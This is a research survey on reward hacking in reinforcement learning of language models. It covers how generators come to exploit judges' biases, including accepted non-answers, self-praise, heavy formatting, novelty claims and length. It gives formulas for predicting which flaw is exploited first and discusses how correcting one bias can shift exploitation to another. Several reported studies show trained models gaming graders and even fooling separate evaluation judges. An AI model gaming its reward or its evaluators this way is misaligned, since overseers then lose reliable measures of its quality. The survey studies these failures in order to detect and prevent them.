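Each run lasted 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once accepted non-answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

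### Which pattern won

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 seeded runs and in none of the three unseeded ones.

| Measured before training | Runs in which the top-ranked pattern was the first exploited |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern had the highest product of false-positive rate and propensity, but not the highest value of either.

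Patterns with higher exposure were also exploited earlier. A pattern that starts with two rewards per step takes off at about step 138 according to the researchers' fitted formula, and one that starts with four takes off at about step 67. No pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step took off in the main runs.

A judge's general accuracy did not reliably predict whether the generator would exploit it. One judge, which other researchers had fine-tuned from an existing model, scored 97.9% on the generator's ordinary answers, while the original model scored 93.3%. Yet the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at checking real answers but also more likely to accept two kinds of non-answer. Newer judges can have similar weaknesses. A 35-billion-parameter model released in 2026 rarely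 or never accepted 13 of the 14 patterns, but it accepted the other one on 85% of problems.

The seeding is a reason for doubt, since non-answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues ran six more tests with just two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples. In each test, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and the pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six tests, within the predicted range of steps. In four other runs, a program automatically rejected one pattern, as a patch would. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any.

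This is strong evidence that propensity matters as well as the judge's weakness, but it comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter generator, short training runs, whole-number mathematics answers and patterns that the researchers planted. They also knew all 14 patterns in advance, and a larger generator might find one that nobody had listed. A non-answer is always wrong, whereas a grand sentence can appear in a good idea or a bad one. Multiplying the two rates seems likely to work for interestingness judges too, but the threshold of 1.92 and the timing formula probably won't carry over.

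### Why exploitation needed hard problems

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the generator exploited a pattern on the hard set but none on the easy set.

The likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts in a group of eight, but only 0.54 if the judge accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. They accepted non-answers equally often on both sets, but each accepted non-answer got a larger advantage on the hard problems. The two sets also came from different sources, which may have contributed.

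A prompt is hard under an interestingness judge when the judge rejects most ideas for it. Making a judge stricter can therefore increase the advantage of any trick that still passes. Tricks have less advantage under a lenient judge, such as OMNI-EPIC's or one with compressed novelty scores and a low pass mark.

### Doing better than the average output

Exposure counts the rewards that outputs with a pattern receive, but not the rewards that other outputs receive. If the judge accepts 60% of all outputs but only 40% of those with the pattern, the pattern will be rewarded many times and still become rarer.

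*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that GRPO changes how common each type of output is much as natural selection would. In the paper's model, a type becomes more common if its reward is above the group's average and less common if it is below, but the change is small when the type is rare. A type that the generator never samples can't become more common.

Lyu and colleagues use the same idea in a second score:

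expected advantage = p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

Here p is the propensity, FPR is the false-positive rate, and q₀ is the *baseline acceptance rate*, the share of outputs the judge accepts at the start. The denominator is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward, which GRPO divides by.

Exposure and expected advantage both ranked the winning pattern first in all 12 main runs with exploitation and in all six two-pattern runs. Expected advantage was slightly better at identifying which patterns the generator would not exploit. If we pick one exploited and one unexploited pattern at random from the 24 core runs, expected advantage ranks the exploited one higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure and 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Most of expected advantage's improvement over exposure came from easy problems, where the judge accepted many patterns about as often as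 it accepted an average answer.

The one wrong prediction based on exposure in the patched runs shows its weakness as a predictor. The pattern with the highest exposure didn't grow, and its false-positive rate was 30%, barely above the baseline of 26%. But expected advantage didn't predict the right pattern in that run either.

The following example uses invented numbers to apply both scores to an interestingness judge that accepts 30% of ideas overall. "Acceptance" is how often the judge approves uninteresting ideas that contain the pattern.

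| Pattern | Propensity | Acceptance | Exposure | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty phrases | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.0900 | 0.065 |
| Padding | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0400 | 0.022 |
| Grand framing | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 0.033 |
| A rare trick | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

For grand framing, the expected advantage is 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.458 = 0.033. Novelty phrases rank first on both scores, mainly because the generator already writes them in a fifth of its ideas. Padding ranks above grand framing on total rewards but below it on expected advantage, because the judge accepts padded ideas only 10 percentage points more often than the average idea, compared with 30 points for grand framing.

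The ranking also depends on the judge's overall acceptance rate. If the judge accepted 42% of all ideas and the four acceptance rates stayed the same, padding would be at a disadvantage and grand framing would overtake novelty phrases. A designer who measures a judge's biases but not that overall rate could therefore predict the wrong exploit.

### Later takeovers

As the winning pattern spreads, the baseline, which is the average acceptance rate, rises toward that pattern's own rate. Once nearly every output shows the pattern, only one that the judge accepts more often can gain on it.

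In six runs, Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern spread rapidly after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often. In three of the two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, though the second's exposure before training had been below 1.5 rewards per step. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had disappeared from the generator's outputs by the time it could have taken over, so the first pattern kept its lead.

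In the invented example, the baseline would rise towards 0.45 as novelty phrases spread. Padding would then start to become less common, while grand framing could still become more common. The rare trick would be reinforced most each time it appeared, if it appeared at all. However, one output could hardly contain more than one of the 14 non-answers, whereas an idea can be padded, grandly framed and full of novelty phrases at once. These patterns may therefore accumulate instead of replacing each other, and a judge might score the combination differently than it scores each part.

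### A good average can hide a bad pattern

Rad and colleagues also derive that if a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, wrong answers as a whole die out, and judging errors only slow the process. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) supports this for programming tests. Training did not amplify wrong answers when the tests were too lenient but still informative.

Lyu's judges met that condition, with accuracies of 93 to 99% on ordinary answers, but the generator still exploited several of them. The reassuring result doesn't cover this case because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to pass. A judge can reject nearly every ordinary mistake and still accept one kind of non-answer 60% of the time. A correct answer would earn more than that non-answer, but the generator has to work out each correct answer separately, whereas it can reuse the non-answer on every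 problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* also warns against relying on averages, because undeserved rewards were concentrated on certain tasks.

An interestingness judge could have the same problem. It might rate good ideas above dull ones on average, as Li and Chen's text-only judge seemed to, but still approve most dull ideas that claim to found a new field.

### When the judge gives a score

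Many interestingness judges return a score instead of a yes or no. For these, a more general calculation predicts which features will grow.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, begin with the ideal result of training with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model:

new probability of y = old probability of y × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here y is an output, r(y) is its reward, and β is the optimization pressure, which rises as the penalty weakens. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the old outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for any numerical reward, including rubric scores.

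Let g(y) measure some feature of the output, such as its length, or be 1 if the output contains grand framing and 0 if it doesn't. Writing E for an average over the outputs before training, the effect of light pressure follows in four steps:

1. The average of g after training is E[g·e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)].
2. When β is small, e^(βr) is approximately 1 + βr, so the average is about (E[g] + βE[gr]) / (1 + βE[r]).
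3. Dividing by 1 + βE[r] is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − βE[r]. Ignoring terms in β², this gives E[g] + β(E[gr] − E[g]E[r]).
4. The expression in the last brackets is the covariance of g and r, which measures how far they rise and fall together.

So under light pressure:

change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

For a feature that an output either has or lacks, the covariance is:

Cov(g, r) = p(1 − p) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

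A weak bias towards a common feature can therefore matter more than a strong bias towards a rare one. Suppose 30% of ideas contain padding and score 0.2 points higher on average than those without it, while 5% use grand framing and score 0.5 points higher than those without it. The covariance with score is 0.042 for padding and 0.024 for grand framing, so padding grows faster at first.

The yes-or-no score is the special case where the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Then E[gr] = p × FPR and E[g]E[r] = p × q₀, so the covariance is p(FPR − q₀), the numerator of the expected-advantage fraction. Lyu's score is this covariance divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

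Covariance doesn't distinguish bias from merit. If a generator's better ideas happen to be longer, its outputs will get longer even if the judge ignores length. Rewriting experiments can separate the two effects, but a forecast of what training will do must account for both.

The approximation also fails under strong pressure, because the exact formula multiplies an output's probability by e^(βr), which greatly favors the highest scores. If one output in 2,000 uses a trick that scores 10 and all the others score 5, the trick's share in the ideal solution rises to about 7% when β is 1 and about 92% when β is 2. The light-pressure formula predicts 0.3% and 0.55%. Shapira and colleagues also show that picking the best of many candidates has a similar effect, since having more candidates gives more weight to features of the very highest scorers.

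In experiments on models that agree with a user's false beliefs, the average reward gap predicted which direction behavior changed, which supports using the calculation for that purpose. The calculation is less reliable for predicting how fast behavior changes, because it describes an ideal end point rather than the path GRPO takes, and because some runs, including Lyu's, use no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

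### Planting a known bias

With a real judge, it is hard to know which of its many biases caused a change in the generator. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding a single bias of their own. Their system, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against a rubric from 0 to 1, and the other adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature:

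reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature

They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions or to answer health questions. The table shows the step at which two signs of exploitation had both appeared: the bonus was adding noticeably to the average reward, and the feature was common among top-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
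|---|---|---|
| Warm or polite phrases | Not exploited | 68 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| A fixed three-part structure | 301 | Not exploited |
| Praise of the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The same bonus therefore took anywhere from 68 to 478 steps to exploit, and in two runs the generator never exploited it.

Wang and colleagues explain the order in which flaws were exploited by how often each feature occurred in answers that were good anyway. For each run, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. The ratios were 1.02 for warm phrases and 0.91 for favored words in health answers, but only 0.57 for self-praise. Instruction-following showed the same pattern, with 1.09 for words, 0.86 for structure and 0.53 for self-praise.

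The covariance formula suggests that this is part of the explanation. Applied to CHERRL's reward, it becomes:

Cov(feature, reward) = p(1 − p) × (rubric-score gap + 0.5)

The gap is the average rubric score of answers with the feature minus that of answers without it. A feature that is more common in good answers has a positive gap, which gives it an early advantage. Frequency also matters. With no gap, a feature in 20% of answers has a covariance 16 times that of a feature in 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generator missed two of the bonuses because the features were rare, but they didn't test this by making the features more common, as Lyu did by seeding them.

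Their extra runs are also evidence against the odds ratio as a full explanation. These runs used bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 for favored words in health answers and for structure in instruction-following. With a bonus of 0.3, the words had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88), yet the generator exploited them 183 steps sooner. With a bonus of 1.0, it again exploited the feature with the lower ratio sooner. These results don't fit their report that features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover. The two cases come from different tasks, which may explain the mismatch, but six main runs are too few to tell.

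A larger bonus did speed up discovery. For favored words in health answers, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Even the smallest bonus is large compared with the biases found in real judges. In the experiments that rewrote whole papers, the score gap between assertive and cautious claims of novelty was about half a point on a ten-point scale. CHERRL's usual bonus was half the scale, so a real bias of the same type might take longer to exploit.

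Features that were easier to write spread faster once discovered. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it used the favored words every time and included self-praise in 95% of attempts, but it produced the three-part structure in only 66%, and that structure also spread most slowly. Claims of novelty and importance are easy to write, so difficulty is unlikely to slow their spread.

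Self-praise was exploited last in both tasks, but flattering framing may be exploited earlier in pitches. Generators probably praise their own work much more often in pitches than in health answers, and self-praise may be more strongly associated with good ideas than with good health answers. Although self-praise was exploited late, it did more harm than favored words. On a health benchmark, the generator trained without a planted bias scored 47.4, the one that learned favored words scored 44.4, and the one that learned self-praise scored 36.1.

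### A sudden exploit after 400 steps

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that nobody had planted. Su trained each of four models with each of four reward mixtures, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions that GPT-4o graded with the correct answer in view. The model's score on a separate set of factual questions stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% over the next few hundred.

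The model hadn't learned the facts. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the right answer. (Su doesn't explain why this sample gave a lower score than the training graph.) The model had begun to write longer answers with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections of made-up context. GPT-4o's grading errors weren't just random, since it gave almost the same grades when Su ran it five times on the same answers.

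To test the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o reformat answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. Scores for the models that hadn't found the exploit rose by 7 to 13 percentage points, or by 12 to 17 when a newer model did the reformatting. The exploiting model's scores fell slightly in three of four tests and rose by 10 points in the other, which suggests that its answers were already getting most of the benefit of formatting.

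Compounding growth could explain a slow start followed by a sudden jump, as with the empty templates in Salimi and colleagues' run. If the rare trick from the worked example starts in one output in 2,000 and training raises its odds by 2% per step, it takes about 235 steps to reach 5% of outputs, where somebody might notice it, and only about 150 more to reach half.

But rarity doesn't fully explain Su's case. Other runs also produced headings, in up to 22% of answers, and GPT-4o preferred formatting from the start. An exposure audit would probably have flagged formatting in several runs. Four of the 16 runs used GPT-4o's grades for factual questions as their only reward, and formatting increased sharply in just one of those. Perhaps the model had to find a particular combination of features, or small differences between the models were enough to cause the increase.

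Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give further reason for caution about predicting when a flaw will be exploited. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when each model reached the point of cheating in at least half of its outputs. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of outputs per problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

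This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' main result, because they compared patterns within one run, where all the patterns share the same settings, while Deng and colleagues compared whole runs. Exposure therefore seems more useful for predicting which pattern comes first than for predicting when it will appear under new settings. To predict timing, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small runs how rewarded behavior spreads. Its predictions of the typical onset under unseen settings were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs with those settings.

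Rare patterns remain difficult to audit by either method. To measure propensity, Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 outputs for each combination of generator version and problem set. The rare trick would appear about twice on average in a sample that size, and about one such sample in seven would miss it. EleutherAI, a research group, has tried to find such exploits early by steering a model towards them and then correcting for the steering, but its estimates early in training were too low by orders of magnitude.

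## What happens when one bias is corrected

Correcting a bias found in an audit can lead the generator to exploit another one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of non-answer, the generator exploited a different kind. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen when a designer corrects a preference for length. They call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that training shifts to another biased feature without improving the outputs.

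### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, on general chat prompts. A reward model called Skywork-V2 scored each answer, and the program subtracted a penalty for every token (a word or part of a word):

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The penalty level λ was 0, 4 or 8. At 8, an answer with 50 extra tokens had to score 4 points higher to offset the added penalty. Each level had four runs of 600 steps, with different random seeds.

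| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open general-knowledge questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated in those answers | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

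The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But at the highest penalty level, the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Models trained without a penalty showed neither change, so the penalty was responsible. The model's tendency to give in when a user challenged its answer didn't change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to the reward model giving confident answers higher scores, and say that hedges were among the first things the language model cut once longer answers were penalized. This is plausible, since they cite earlier findings that models write more when they are uncertain and that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. But they didn't test whether the reward model's scoring of confidence caused the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage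 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence, so an excessive penalty might simply have made the model worse at answering. The accuracy figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

There may also have been little length bias to correct. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token cap may have limited the growth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that a standard test misses, but weaker evidence that a second bias caused the damage.

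### Why a fixed test can't detect substitution

Designers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of texts, where it looks successful if the judge no longer favors long texts and still agrees with people. This result may not carry over to training, because the judge then scores the generator's own outputs, in which length may correlate with different features.

Correcting a judge's length bias can have opposite side effects on two generators, even when the judge, the correction and the fixed test are the same. Suppose the judge gives a bonus for length. One generator writes long pitches because it lists caveats, and the other because it repeats claims of novelty. Once the bonus is removed, both write less. The first generator's pitches then sound more confident, while the second's make fewer novelty claims.

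The covariance formula for light training pressure gives the approximate size of the side effect. If the judge gave b points per word, removing that bonus changes the average of another feature g, compared with training on the uncorrected judge, by:

change in the average of g ≈ −β × b × Cov(g, length)

If the generator's confident pitches tend to be short, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, so confidence rises. A fixed test made of other texts may have a different covariance, and knowing the true quality of every text in the test wouldn't fix that.

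Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four generators for which every possible score on the fixed test is identical, yet the same correction has four different results:

| True quality after the correction | No other biased feature changes | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution |

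The definition counts a change in either direction, so a welcome drop in novelty claims would also count as a side effect or substitution. The proof depends on the test texts differing from the generator's outputs. A designer who has a sample of the generator's own outputs and knows the training pressure could estimate the result of training by giving high-scoring outputs more weight. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors outputs that the generator rarely wrote at first, such as the trick in the previous section.

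The alternative is to optimize against the corrected reward and examine the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either doing a short training run or picking the best of many outputs, then comparing the results with those from the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover quality, rated by a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria, and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the test with two generators from different model families. A good result would still show only that none of the measured features had replaced the corrected bias.

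### What thirty published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in models trained on preferences:

- For five of the methods, true quality fell in at least one setting. In two of these cases, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve papers reported better quality in the optimized model's outputs but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect.
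- The other 13 didn't measure the change in quality on those outputs.

None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized model's outputs. The survey shows only that the published evidence can't establish that most corrections succeed, not that most of them fail.

One of the re-tested methods, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward rises with length and subtracts that trend. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over all prompts together, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. Selection depends on the second correlation, as it did with Landesberg's judge. The accuracy of the chosen answers to school mathematics problems fell only slightly on average, from 62.1% to 61.2%, though it fell by 3.6 points with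 one reward model.

### If an interestingness judge stopped favoring length

None of these experiments removed an interestingness judge's length preference and then trained a generator against the judge, so the following predictions are inferences from related results.

If the reward is corrected for length bias, the generator seems most likely to exploit the judge's preference for confidence instead. Caveats take up space, so a generator that writes shorter pitches may drop them, and judges of research papers already score hedged versions lower. The length correction and the judge's remaining bias would then both favor pitches without caveats.

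Claims of novelty could also become more common because they are short. "For the first time" is four words, while explaining how the screw-sorting robot ignores factory noise might take thirty, so a penalty on every word penalizes the explanation much more. The penalty might also lead a generator to leave out references to earlier work or never say how its idea would work. A judge could miss these omissions or fill in the missing mechanism itself.

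Correcting length bias could cause GRPO to strengthen another bias, even one unrelated to length. Suppose length adds 1 point to a pitch's score and a novelty claim adds 0.3. A group contains four pitches: one long, one with a novelty claim, one with both and one with neither. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.52, so the claim raises a pitch's advantage by 0.57. If the designer removes the length bonus, the claim still adds 0.3 points but becomes the only source of variation in the scores. The standard deviation falls to 0.15, and the claim raises the advantage by 2.

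A large length bias may still be worth correcting despite these side effects. But a flat length penalty is risky when the judge has no such bias, and several recent judges already give padded text lower scores.

### Removing a bias from inside a reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases from a reward model's internal calculations:

1. The reward model reads pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, such as length.
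2. The program records the hidden state for each answer, just before the model turns it into a score.
3. It subtracts the average state for short answers from the average for long ones. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents length.
4. For every new answer, it removes the part of the hidden state that lies along this direction, then calculates the score.

Five reward models scored answers to school mathematics problems, including correct answers of about 170 words, padded correct answers of about 480 words, and wrong answers. An older model was much better at choosing the correct answer when that answer was padded. Padding made several newer models worse at this, and they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced the bias in both cases, whereas a flat length penalty would make the newer models' bias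 against long answers worse.

The method also helped with hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and removing the hedging direction recovered some of that loss. For position bias, the method clearly helped three of the five models.

The method failed to correct the models' tendency to agree with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on 24 to 63% of the questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing the agreement direction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also consider a preference for particular models' writing styles too complex for this method, so the method is unlikely to fix self-preference.

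A bias toward claims of novelty may be just as hard to remove. If researchers with original results tend to say so, a reward model could represent "claims to be new" and "is new" in much the same way. Removing the direction that represents claims might then make the model worse at recognizing novelty. Removing a direction also requires access to the judge's hidden states, which companies don't normally provide for models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

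Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The loss is small, but a fixed test like this can't rule out substitution. A better test used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. With the length direction removed, the chosen answers beat the original choices for four of the five models after an adjustment for length, but won only 46.2% of the time for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth led both this paper and the survey, so the evidence that their method beats Huang and colleagues' comes from its developers. They also didn't train a generator on the corrected rewards. Training one with both the length and hedging directions removed would show whether this prevents the rise in confidence.

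### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Both a length penalty and a direction require the designer to identify the bias first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses language models to look for unknown biases. One model reads answers with their rewards and suggests features that high-scoring answers share. Another rewrites answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The method keeps features that raise the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges undesirable, and a model proposes variations on them for the next round.

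The search examined Skywork-V2, the reward model from the length-penalty experiment. Across 20 topics, it produced 17 candidate biases, and tests on new prompts confirmed 10 of them. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words when users asked about politics. The search found this partly by luck, because a typo in one sampled answer led it to test spelling errors and then repeated words, which both lowered the reward, and finally extra spaces, which raised it.

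Another confirmed bias was toward unsourced quotations from named officials, similar to the invented reference to Hartmann. In a follow-up test on questions about made-up events, adding false details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, but Claude preferred the versions with those details only 16% of the time.

This kind of search can find odd biases that a designer would never think to list. But Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep length and content about the same, so the search is poorly suited to finding verbosity bias. They also didn't test expressed confidence, which Lamparth and colleagues, who used the same reward model, suspect took the place of length. Because the search starts from existing answers, it could also miss patterns that become common only during training.

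The choice of reference judge is a bigger problem for interestingness. The search counts a feature as a bias only if Claude rates it unfavorably. If Claude and the judge under test both rate a grand claim of novelty favorably, the search will discard that feature. Human ratings could replace Claude's verdicts, but they cost more. To predict whether a generator will exploit a confirmed bias, the designer also has to measure the feature's propensity.

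### Judges from other model families

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and science questions, rewarding each answer for every criterion it met on a detailed list. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. To check what the model had learned, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged its answers against the same criteria every 25 steps, without affecting the reward.

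The researchers looked at criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

A better judge therefore reduced exploitation but didn't end it. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They treated a partly met requirement as fully met, credited points the answer hadn't made, or accepted something merely related. Salimi and colleagues' judge also credited missing content, which led it to reward empty templates.

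The panel of three models didn't catch flaws in the criteria when it used them to judge. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it compared answers without them. About 90% of the available reward was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Having a panel judge both with and without the criteria is therefore more informative than adding judges who all use the same criteria.

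Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They had the generator write answers with the criteria in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers when the criteria were removed. With the weaker judge, this likelihood stopped rising partway through training, close to when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept climbing. A designer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the criteria are good.

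A panel of judges from several model families can catch one judge's misreadings and much of its self-preference, but it is less likely to catch a taste that the families share. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' six reviewer models came from several developers but shared a preference for confident wording, so a panel of them would probably miss that bias. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel could share weaknesses with the judges it checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares the training judge with a stronger one from another family, likewise treats the stronger judge as the best available estimate of quality, not as the truth.

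Even if the panel is kept out of the reward, generators can learn to fool it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which generators trained against judges that reason before deciding also learned to fool the separate evaluation judge. Their outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.
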